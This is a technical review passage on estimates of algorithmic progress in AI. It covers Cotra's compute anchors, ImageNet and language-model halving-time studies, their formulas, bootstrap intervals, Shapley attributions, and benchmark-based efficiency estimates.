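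The halving times for the neural network anchors leave out one possible saving. Researchers might find ways to shorten the horizon, for instance by having people judge a model's work before its long-run results are known, or by breaking a long task into short ones. Cotra thought it more plausible that such methods could bring the horizon down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She said her model did not make short horizons more likely over time, as a more accurate one would. The omission could be large, because going from the long to the short horizon saves about six orders of magnitude, a hundred times more than the long-horizon ceiling allows.

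Cotra defines a requirement under 2020 algorithms as the training compute needed after researchers have worked on the problem for about two to five years, not the compute needed with designs already published. Her 2020 medians may therefore already include part of the improvement that a halving time implies for the early 2020s.

### Breakthroughs

The halving times cover what Cotra calls incremental progress, the steady improvement of network designs and learning methods. She distinguishes this from breakthroughs, which would make it broadly feasible to train a transformative model when doing so had been astronomically difficult or impossible. A halving time cannot describe a breakthrough, because there may be no finite requirement to halve.

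Breakthroughs matter most for the 10% case in which even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra's spreadsheet takes separate probabilities of this case for 2025 and 2100. A user can lower the probability between those dates, say from 10% to 3%, to represent the growing chance that somebody finds a workable method. In her written account of the anchors, Cotra is more cautious and leaves this chance out. In both versions, a breakthrough does not make any of the six anchors' requirements fall faster.

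### When the ceilings take effect

One order of magnitude is 3.32 halvings, the base-2 logarithm of ten. At a constant pace, the time to a ceiling is therefore

years to ceiling = 3.32 × ceiling in orders of magnitude × halving time in years

For the lifetime anchor, a reduction of two orders of magnitude takes 6.6 halvings, or 23 years at 3.5 years each. According to Epoch AI, the spreadsheet's forecasts start in 2025 because Cotra expected training budgets to grow unusually fast before then and more slowly afterwards. The last column also counts from 2025.

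| Anchor | Halvings to ceiling | Years to ceiling | Year reached, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 6.6 | 23 | 2048 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 6.6 | 20 | 2045 |
| Genome | 10.0 | 30 | 2055 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 10.0 | 20 | 2045 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 13.3 | 27 | 2052 |
| Evolution | 16.6 | 33 | 2058 |

Starting in 2020 would make every date five years earlier. Progress in the forecast slows as it approaches a ceiling, so the requirements reach each level later than the table shows.

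At the assumed pace, all six anchors would reach their ceilings by 2058, six years after Cotra's median date of 2052, and their requirements would hardly change for the rest of the century. Without ceilings, the same rates of progress from 2025 to 2100 would reduce the requirements by 6.5 orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor, 7.5 for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and 11.3 for the other three. The 2100 medians therefore depend almost entirely on the ceilings, while the halving times mainly affect the decades before 2060.

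Cotra argues that anchors that require less compute leave less room for improvement. This explains why her ceilings rise from two orders of magnitude to five, but not why they start at two. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold improvement (1.6 orders of magnitude) in image classifiers over the seven years to 2019. For the short-horizon anchor, which has a fifth of her total weight, Cotra allowed a 100-fold improvement over the following eighty years.

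## A statistical estimate from published image models: nine months

Erdil and Besiroglu used 124 published ImageNet results and did not retrain any models. They estimated the training compute behind each result and fitted a formula that relates accuracy to compute, data and the calendar year. The formula gives a halving time of about nine months, compared with 16 months from retraining old and new networks to AlexNet's accuracy.

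They preferred published results because researchers usually publish a network at a scale that suits it, whereas a retrained network must be trained to an accuracy that somebody else chose. Scale matters because some improvements help at any size, while others help only in large networks. In a 2022 experiment that they cite, Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature Vision Transformer, a modern design, only as much compute as a 1989 network had used, and it performed badly.

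Most of the papers do not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from each network's design, the number of training images and the number of epochs. They kept at most three networks per paper. They left out re-implementations of older networks because they found the reported accuracies unreliable. They also left out networks designed by automated search, which they expected to scale differently. That rule excludes EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold gain in the retraining study.

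### Accuracy as a compute term times a data term

The formula predicts top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which a network's single best guess is correct. AlexNet scores about 63% on this test, which is stricter than the five-guess version. (One passage in the paper gives 36.7%, which is AlexNet's error rate.) Apart from random error, accuracy P is

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C stands for compute and D for data:

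C = α₁ + α_Year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_Year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

Compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and 1.28 million images. C rises when a developer uses more compute, and D rises when a developer uses more data. Both also rise a little every year as algorithms improve. Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of data limits accuracy however much compute a developer uses.

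| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Compute term for AlexNet | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| α_Year | Yearly improvement in using compute | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | Benefit of more compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β₁ | Data term for AlexNet | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| β_Year | Yearly improvement in using data | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
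| β_data | Benefit of more data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

For AlexNet both logarithms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the actual 63%. With the same compute and images but 2022 methods, the predicted accuracy is 81%.

At high accuracies the formula looks much like an ordinary scaling law. The error rate is then roughly A/compute^0.154 + B/data^0.063, with A and B shrinking every year. Hoffmann's law for language models has the same shape, but it uses model size in place of compute and keeps A and B fixed.

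The estimate separates the effect of compute from that of better algorithms by comparing networks from the same year that used different amounts of compute, then networks from different years that used similar amounts. This works only if the year is a good stand-in for the quality of the algorithms, because the formula treats all networks from one year as equally advanced. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this assumption clearly false when discussing a language-model estimate that also relies on it, since some labs have better algorithms and data than others. The error could make the estimated pace either too fast or too slow.

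The formula also assumes a constant pace. Erdil and Besiroglu made this assumption because they had too few networks, most of them from later years, to estimate the pace for each year separately. They warn that their result is not evidence that the pace was constant.

### From the coefficients to nine months

Suppose that t years pass and a developer uses half as much compute. The compute term stays the same if the improvement in algorithms exactly makes up for the loss:

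α_Year × t = α_compute × ln 2

Solving for t gives the halving time:

t = ln 2 × α_compute / α_Year = 0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years

That is about 8 months. The published figure of 8.95 months is a little longer because it is the average over many bootstrap datasets, not the ratio of the two best estimates. Some of those datasets yield a very small α_Year, and dividing by it gives a very long halving time, which raises the average. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of 10-fold to 1.4-fold per year.

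The paper also puts the yearly growth in effective compute at 100.96%. This is the ratio of α_Year to α_compute, so it is a continuously compounded rate. It corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 a year and a halving time of about 8 months, rather than the 12 months implied by reading it as one doubling a year.

### How much of the accuracy gain came from algorithms

The value of a better algorithm depends on how much compute a network already has, so we cannot work out from a halving time how much of the improvement in accuracy came from algorithms. For example, ten years of better algorithms and 100 times the compute, with the same images, raise AlexNet's predicted accuracy from 60.7% to 84.3%. If the algorithms improve first, they add 20.3 points and the compute then adds 3.3. If the compute increases first, it adds 10.5 points and the algorithms then add 13.1.

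Erdil and Besiroglu handle this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They calculate each factor's contribution for every possible order of the changes and take the average. In the example, algorithms get 16.7 of the 23.6 points, or 71%, and compute gets the rest. The real comparisons also include data, so there are six orders to average.

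| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | No increase |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | No increase |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across the paper's eleven pairs of networks, algorithms account for 25% to 71% of the gain. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu's (2022) summary of their paper, gives a rough overall split of 45% for algorithms, 45% for compute and 10% for data. Measuring the gains in log-odds instead of percentage points changes the share of algorithms by less than two points in any comparison.

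Algorithms have a smaller share in the later comparisons because the later networks used far more compute and data. This does not show that algorithms were improving more slowly, since the formula assumes a constant pace.

Better algorithms mostly saved compute rather than data. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, better use of compute explains 60% of the gain in accuracy, and better use of data explains 5%. Across the comparisons, the contribution from compute is four to eleven times the contribution from data. But the evidence about data is thin. The interval for β_Year includes zero, and one of the two researchers pointed out in comments on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* on the online forum LessWrong that more than half of the networks were trained on exactly the same images. Without a statistical penalty on extreme values, about 5% of the bootstrap datasets gave unrealistic estimates of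 the value of more data.

These shares do not predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. A commenter on the same post objected that researchers discover better algorithms by running many experiments, so compute is itself a cause of algorithmic progress. Another replied that most of those experiments are small and could continue even if the largest training runs stopped growing. The Shapley values cannot resolve this disagreement because they include only the compute used in the final training run.

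### Whether an easy threshold explains the 16 months

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for why their halving time is shorter than the one from retraining. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy threshold, which makes algorithmic progress look slow. An old method can reach a low accuracy with modest extra compute, so a better algorithm saves little. But the old method may need vastly more compute to reach a high accuracy, or may never reach it, so a better algorithm seems to save almost all of the compute.

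They illustrate this with halving times for five thresholds. The yearly gains follow from those.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9x |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.1x |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000x |

The longest halving time is more than ten times the shortest, and the paper concludes that the choice of threshold can change the estimate by about a factor of ten. But nearly all of that spread comes from the 88% row. From 60% to 84%, the halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4. At 60%, the threshold closest to AlexNet's accuracy, the halving time is 7.7 months, less than half of 16 months.

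These numbers seem to be calculated from the fitted formula, not measured separately. With the published coefficients, 1.28 million images and the year set to 2017, the formula gives 7.7, 7.4, 6.7 and 5.4 months for the first four thresholds. It also accounts for the collapse in halving time at 88%. With that many images, the data term caps accuracy at 86% in 2012 and at 88% in 2022. The compute requirement rises towards infinity near the cap, so even a tiny rise in the cap reduces it enormously. The 250,000-fold yearly gain comes from this effect and does not reflect a real pace of research.

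The formula could not produce 16 months at an even easier threshold either. It assumes the same yearly improvement in the compute term at every accuracy, so its halving time never exceeds the 8 months derived above. The table therefore does not support the easy-threshold explanation, but this assumption also prevents it from being a fair test.

A comparison with the retrained networks suggests that the formula fails at low accuracies. A halving time of 7.7 months would cut the compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of about 1,900 in seven years, whereas Hernandez and Brown measured a factor of 44. One nineteen-hundredth of AlexNet's training compute would pay for about a quarter of an epoch on ShuffleNet, the cheapest network per image that they tested. It is very hard to believe that a network could learn to classify photographs that well after seeing a quarter of them once. (At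 the slow end of the 95% interval, the predicted factor is only 10, so the measured 44 is well within the uncertainty.)

In the LessWrong comments, one of the two researchers warned against using the formula for unusual combinations of compute, data and algorithms. Recent methods with a tiny budget are one such combination. Techniques for large networks often do worse than older methods when scaled down, and few people try to make networks work well on very small budgets.

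Progress may therefore have been slower at AlexNet's accuracy than at higher accuracies, even though the formula cannot capture such a difference. The harder ResNet-50 threshold provides one small check. Hernandez and Brown reported a halving time of 17 months at that threshold, which counts against this explanation. The recalculated 11 to 14 months would fit it better, but is still too long to account for the nine-month estimate.

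### Whether re-implementations hide software gains

The other explanation concerns software. Chip makers and others keep improving the code libraries that run a network's calculations, such as Nvidia's cuDNN. Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software, so those networks benefited from the improvements. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this makes the old networks look more efficient than they were and hides part of the progress.

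The retraining study counted operations, not time or money, which weakens the argument, because a faster library makes each operation quicker without reducing the number that a network needs. Hernandez and Brown list better use of chips, faster low-level code and lower-precision arithmetic as gains they did not count. The nine-month estimate also relies on counting operations, so it mostly leaves out these gains too.

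Software could still matter a little in two ways. For some networks, Erdil and Besiroglu may have had to estimate compute by multiplying training time by the chips' top speed and an assumed utilisation, often 30%. If real utilisation rose over the years, this would overstate the compute of old networks and understate that of new ones, which would look like algorithmic progress. A modern copy of a network can also start from better initial parameter values than the original, as the copy of AlexNet did, and this changes how many operations it needs.

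Neither effect seems big enough. Over seven years, a 9-month halving time implies a 645-fold gain, about 15 times the 44-fold gain measured by retraining. Nobody has shown that modern software gave the old networks close to a 15-fold advantage in operations.

The two studies also cover different networks. The retraining study follows the most efficient network at each date and stops in 2019. The fitted formula describes published networks, most of which aimed for high accuracy rather than low compute, and includes large Vision Transformers from later years. The gap between the estimates could also be due to chance, since 16 months lies well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months. Erdil and Besiroglu call the two estimates consistent.

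### Progress that counts only on ImageNet

Both image-classifier estimates depend on ImageNet, and some of the progress on it may be useless for other tasks. In the LessWrong comments, one of the two researchers called ImageNet a bad benchmark and said they had used it only because older networks had no results on better ones. The researcher cited experiments in which training networks to resist deliberately misleading images lowered their ImageNet accuracy but helped them learn other, more varied tasks. Developers can thus raise ImageNet scores by fitting their methods to its peculiarities, and the formula counts this as algorithmic progress.

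The same researcher expected slower progress towards human-level AI, partly because researchers can work on a benchmark directly, as Cotra also argued. The researcher advised against forecasting AI timelines with a point estimate as fast as one doubling of efficiency a year, even though that rate is slower than the nine-month figure.

Other kinds of software have improved at very different speeds. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, lists doubling times of nine months for computer vision, two years for programs that solve logic puzzles called SAT problems, and 6.3 years for linear programming, a common method of optimisation. It describes such figures as coarse averages over many different problems. Estimates can differ widely even for one kind of problem. Cotra used a doubling time of 13 months for mixed-integer programming software. A later study that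 Erdil and Besiroglu cite ran old and new solvers on the same machines and found about a 50-fold gain over roughly two decades, which is a doubling time of about three and a half years.

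## A statistical estimate from language models: about eight months

In 2024 Erdil and Besiroglu extended their method to language models, together with Anson Ho and six other researchers. They collected published test scores from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which efficiency improves with the calendar year. People usually quote the result as a halving time of about eight months, which is a reasonable rounding of several estimates. However, the estimate from the researchers' preferred formula fell from 8.4 months in the March 2024 preprint to 6.1 months in the conference version later that year.

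### The models and their scores

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

Ho and colleagues used perplexity on three standard tests. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 share a test text taken from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank consists mostly of newspaper articles. Researchers have reported scores on these tests for many years, so the small networks of 2012 can be compared with much larger recent models.

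The search turned up about 410 models in 226 papers, and the researchers tested 25 models themselves. The formula requires a model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. All four were available for about 231 models, whose training compute spans eight orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues left out models that look up text while answering, models that learned from a larger model's outputs, and models designed by automated search, because they expected these to scale differently.

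The scores are not perfectly comparable. Ho and colleagues found that about 85% of the models had trained on the test's official training text but not the test text itself, and another 2% had trained on neither. The remaining 13% or so had trained on the test text too, which should inflate their scores. Refitting the formula to the 85% alone gave a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 months for the whole dataset, so the models trained on the test text don't seem to have much effect on the result.

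### A scaling law whose two terms shrink each year

Ho and colleagues take Hoffmann's scaling law and let its two terms, one for parameters and one for training text, also shrink with time:

L = (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_Year × t) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_Year × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The formula drops Hoffmann's constant E, the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are, because the data were too poor to estimate it.

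Shrinking the first term over time has the same effect as giving the model more parameters. After t years, a model with N parameters performs as if it had

N × e^((α_Year / α_param) × t)

parameters under the reference year's methods. Ho and colleagues call this the effective model size, and they define effective data in the same way. The exponent α_param matters because it determines how many extra parameters a given improvement in loss is worth. If adding parameters helps only a little, then even a small improvement from better methods is worth a great many of them.

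### Choosing among ninety versions of the formula

This is one way to add a time trend to a scaling law. The researchers tried 15 structures, each with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large coefficients, for a total of 90 versions. Some structures allowed progress only in the use of parameters or only in the use of data. Others gave each test its own coefficients, gave transformers their own exponents, or let the exponents change over the years.

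They compared the versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting a formula to every model except one, predicting the omitted model's loss, and repeating this for every model. A formula that only fits the quirks of the dataset will predict these losses poorly.

The preferred version has separate constants A and B for each test but a single set of exponents and yearly rates. It accounts for about 91% of the variation in the scores it had to predict. A version with separate yearly rates for each test predicted slightly better. The difference was negligible in the preprint (an average squared error of 0.0485 against 0.0486) but larger in the conference paper (0.042 against 0.048). The researchers kept the simpler version partly because it yields one halving time instead of three.

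Cross-validation provides decent evidence that algorithms improved at all. In the preprint, formulas with no time trend had errors about 30% larger than the preferred formula. A formula in which progress could only change the exponents did no better than one with no progress. Ho and colleagues concluded that this kind of progress had been negligible.

They also rejected a formula that uses total compute in place of parameters and data, which gave a halving time of only one to five months. It absurdly treats a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens as equal to a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. The statistical case against the formula has weakened since the preprint, where its prediction error was 0.72, about 15 times that of the preferred formula. The conference version's table gives an error of 0.055, not much higher than the preferred formula's, although the text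 still describes the formula as far worse than all the others.

### From the coefficients to the halving time

| Coefficient | What it measures | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_Year | Yearly improvement in using parameters | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| α_param | Benefit of more parameters | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| β_Year | Yearly improvement in using data | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| β_data | Benefit of more data | 0.040 | 0.030 |

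Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute is proportional to effective model size times effective data, and their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = α_Year / α_param + β_Year / β_data

With the preprint's coefficients this is

0.004 / 0.068 + 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 per year

and the halving time is

ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years

or about 8.7 months. (The 0.96 is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to a gain of 2.6x a year.) The published figure of 8.4 months is the median over 100 bootstrap datasets, and the small difference could come from that or from rounding in the coefficients. The same sum for the conference version gives 1.25 per year, or 6.6 months, against a published median of 6.1.

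Almost all of the measured progress is in the use of data. Data efficiency accounts for 0.90 of the 0.96 in the preprint, and the contribution of parameter efficiency is slightly negative in the conference version. Unlike the formula for image classifiers, this one has no separate term for compute, so a method that learns more from each token, and therefore needs fewer tokens and less compute, counts as better use of data. This difference may explain why the result looks like the opposite of the one for image classifiers, where better algorithms mostly saved compute rather than data. Better training text also counts as better use of data, because the formula does not separate its effect from that of a better algorithm.

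The split is also unstable. In the preprint, the 95% intervals for both yearly coefficients include zero. Across bootstrap datasets, a high value for one tends to come with a low value for the other, so their combined effect varies less than either alone. Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes led to most of the gains being attributed to parameters instead, while the overall halving time was much more stable.

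The exponents are a bigger worry. With the preprint's values, a tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the model-size term by only about 14%, whereas under Hoffmann's law, with exponents of around 0.3, it halves the term. The fitted formula is closer to an older, flatter scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. Ho and colleagues suggest that they cannot distinguish Kaplan's law from Hoffmann's with their dataset. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and the two curves have similar slopes over much of that range. The halving time is proportional to the exponents, so if the true exponents are larger and the yearly coefficients stay the same, progress was slower. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives a rough first estimate that the published pace could be about nine times too fast for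 this reason.

### The preprint and the conference version

| Estimate of the halving time | Preprint, with 95% interval | Conference version, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several formulas combined | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Preferred formula plus a constant E | 8.8 months (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 months (2.4 to 10.8) |
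| Preferred formula plus a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 months (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 months (2.6 to 11.8) |
| Adjusted for similar models from one paper | 8.1 months (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 months (1.5 to 9.9) |

Between the preprint and the conference version, Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected the errors they found, which shortened the estimated halving time from 8.4 months to 6.1. As they point out, the change was well within the uncertainty they had already reported, but it is large for a data check, raising the yearly gain from 2.7x to 3.9x. Over ten years, the preprint's rate would compound to a gain of about 20,000x and the conference version's to more than 800,000x.

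The conference version also combines formulas differently. The preprint pooled the ten combinations of structure and penalty that predicted best, so the same structure could appear several times. The conference version uses each structure once, with its best penalty, so the pool reflects more of the disagreement between structures.

The intervals in the two columns look more alike than they are, because the conference version mostly reports 90% intervals. It once labels the range from 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval, but the abstract and a footnote show that it is 90%. The equivalent 95% intervals are 2.4 to 14.8 months for the preferred formula and 0.9 to 24.6 months for the combination. With a halving time of 0.9 months, efficiency would improve about 10,000-fold in a year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very short halving times and say they report them for transparency.

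In the preprint, every estimate in the table rounds to eight or nine months. In the conference version, only the combination comes close to eight, while every estimate based on the preferred formula lies between 4.5 and 6.1 months. The abstract still gives "approximately every 8 months", and the conclusion gives seven to eight, but the headline figure now depends on averaging over formulas that the researchers did not choose as their main one.

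Not all later writers use the revised figures. Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, still uses 8.4 months with the preprint's interval, and Epoch AI's summary of the study gives 5 to 14 months. In a 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho puts the estimate at 3x a year, a halving time of 7.6 months. He also mentions that Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, which did not change the numbers very much.

How training text is counted affects the estimate more than the choices in the table do. In the rule that compute equals 6 × N × D, D is the number of tokens a model processes, including repeats. The main estimate instead sets D to the size of the text, regardless of the number of passes, which some papers report as between 100 and 1,000. When the researchers counted repeats, with or without a discount for their lower value, the preprint's estimates ranged from 3.5 to 9.2 months and the conference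 version's from 1.7 to 5.8. For many models, they had to guess that there had been only one pass or leave the model out. They kept the size of the text in the main estimate mainly for simplicity, and because counting every repeat in full would overstate what a model learns from its hundredth pass.

The formula also assumes a constant pace. To test this, the researchers let the pace change once, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated pace was faster after the change in every case, but only the change at 2017 made a pronounced difference. They saw no strong evidence of a large acceleration and warned that their dataset was too small to detect a modest one.

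### Looking for the savings directly

In the preprint, Ho and colleagues also ran a simpler check that doesn't use the scaling law. They picked well-known models, found later models with about the same loss, and measured how quickly the compute needed fell. The halving time was 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, a 2019 model from the chip maker Nvidia; 5.9 months for OpenAI's GPT-2; and 6.9 months for Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind.

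Much of the gap between 14.9 and 5.9 months probably comes from having only a handful of models in each comparison. The researchers took the gap as a sign that the result depends on the performance threshold, but the thresholds for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 are almost the same. The first comparison covers models with a loss between 2.87 and 3.06, and the second covers an overlapping range, from 2.79 to 2.93.

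The ranges are also wide compared with the progress they are supposed to measure. By the study's estimate, a year of better algorithms lowers perplexity by about 10%, or the loss by about 0.1. Two models at opposite ends of the Megatron-LM range differ by nearly twice that, so models that count as equally good can be almost two years of progress apart.

The conference version drops the GPT-2 and Gopher results. It gives halving times of 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi, a transformer that tracks word order differently. Both are longer than 11.3 months, the upper end of the preferred formula's 90% interval, but fall within the wider interval of the combined formulas. Ho and colleagues do not rely on these checks because so few models have both a suitable score and known compute. Still, the revised checks suggest slower progress than the preprint's did, while the preferred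 formula suggests faster progress.

### The transformer and Chinchilla

The time trend spreads progress evenly over the years, but some of it came in jumps. The largest jump probably came from the transformer, which replaced older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, that read text one token at a time. To estimate its effect, the researchers added a factor that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same percentage. They fitted this factor using data from 103 transformers and 127 other models.

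In the preprint, the transformer lowers the loss by only 4.6%, but its compute-equivalent gain is 7.2x, with a 95% interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. The gain is large because loss falls slowly with compute in the fitted formula, so an older design would need far more compute to match that 4.6% reduction. The 7.2x figure is for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and the gain falls to 6.6x at 10^22 FLOP. The conference version raises the estimate to 9.6x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 34.5x.

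Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth nearly two years of average progress. They tried to measure the pace without it by refitting the formula to only the models with other designs, but these provided too little data for a reliable estimate. The preprint's central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that algorithms were getting worse.

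The study also examines a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan's scaling law had led them to train very large models on relatively little text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that smaller models trained on more text did better for the same compute, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. The preprint puts the gain from this change at 1.75x for models the size of GPT-2 and 4x for models the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The conference version lowers these figures to 1.25x and 1.6x. Epoch AI's summary, which uses the higher figures, equates the change with 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. At the same pace, the lower figures would equal about three to five months.

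### How much came from compute

Ho and colleagues conclude that larger training runs improved language models more than better algorithms did. They divided the credit using Shapley values, as in the study of image classifiers. Across their twelve comparisons, 60% to 95% of the improvement came from bigger models and more data, and 5% to 40% from algorithms. The preprint's figures include these:

| Comparison | Bigger models | More data | Better algorithms |
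|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to transformer (2018) | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 56% | 31% | 13% |

For the step from the LSTM to the transformer, the formula behind this table attributes 79% of the improvement to size, even though the transformer was the most important new design of the period. The formula has no separate factor for transformers. It calculates algorithmic progress only from elapsed time, so the two years between the models count as two years of average progress.

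Algorithms account for a smaller share in most of the later comparisons. The researchers considered whether innovation had slowed after the transformer, but found no sign of a slowdown after 2018. They think it more likely that spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved.

A rougher calculation also suggests, less securely, that compute contributed more than algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every six months, which gives 18 doublings over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. (Ho and colleagues put the growth at about a million-fold, which would take 20.) A halving time of 7.5 months gives only 14.4 doublings from algorithms. But the conference version's preferred 6.1 months gives 17.7, which makes the two contributions practically equal. The Shapley values in that version still attribute more to compute, because the particular models compared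 grew so much.

### The 22,000-fold gain

Those 14.4 doublings are the source of the study's most quoted number:

2^(108 / 7.5) = 2^14.4 ≈ 22,000

Taken literally, the estimate implies that a developer in 2014 would have needed about 22,000 times as much compute as one in 2023 to reach the same performance. This factor is very sensitive to the halving time. Over the same 108 months, the preprint's halving time of 8.4 months would give a factor of about 7,400, and the conference version's 6.1 months would give about 210,000.

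Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and warn that their data contain no gain of 22,000x, or even 10,000x. They would not expect one, since early researchers probably never trained language models with enormous amounts of compute. Most models in the data used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range that spans a factor of 25,000, so observing the full gain would require an early model near the top of that range and a recent model near the bottom with the same loss.

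The researchers also caution that an innovation's value can depend on the size of the training run. Some older techniques may stop helping as models grow, and some recent ones may do little or nothing for small models. LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. The researchers therefore see no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the 22,000x figure at small scales and could account for a gain of less than 100x.

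## Estimates from benchmark scores and prices

The eight-month halving time measures how quickly the compute needed to predict text has fallen, but much of the recent progress in language models has come from training with other goals. After the main training run, developers use post-training, in which a model learns from human ratings or from practice on problems with checkable answers. Since late 2024 they have also trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Neither step aims to improve a model's predictions of text such as Wikipedia articles, so a model can get much better at mathematics while its perplexity hardly changes.

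The omission is large. According to a list of estimates from Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. This was a one-time gain rather than a yearly rate, but a tenfold gain would take more than two years at a halving time of eight months.

Later studies therefore replace the loss with benchmark scores, the share of a set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. But the best models often reach the maximum score on a new benchmark within a year or two, and a test hard enough for 2025 models would have given 2020 models scores near zero. To cover several years, researchers have to combine many benchmarks into one scale.

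### The least compute that reaches a given score

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher (2025) used a simple method to estimate efficiency gains in models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, leaving out the least certain estimates, and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For thresholds five points apart on the index, Scher listed each model that reached the threshold with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of these models' compute against release date gives the yearly efficiency gain.

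| Index score reached | Record-setting models | Period | Gain per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16x | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70x | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11x | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9x | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210x | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17x | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26x | 8 |
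| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17x | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000x | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2x | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11x | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6x | 0 |

Scher chose the weights by judgement, giving more to thresholds with more record-setting models. The weighted average, taken on a logarithmic scale, is 57x a year, a halving time of two months. The median of all twelve thresholds is 16x a year, a halving time of three months.

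Much of the difference comes from the 45-point threshold. Without it, the weighted average drops to 25x. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 45 points, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, and Scher acknowledges that no one developed a tenfold efficiency improvement in that week. Dropping Grok 3 still leaves a rate of about 3,000x a year at this threshold, which is no more believable. The larger problem is fitting a yearly rate to six models spread over seven months. At the 10-point threshold, removing one of the three models can change the estimate to anything between 1.2x and 10 million x.

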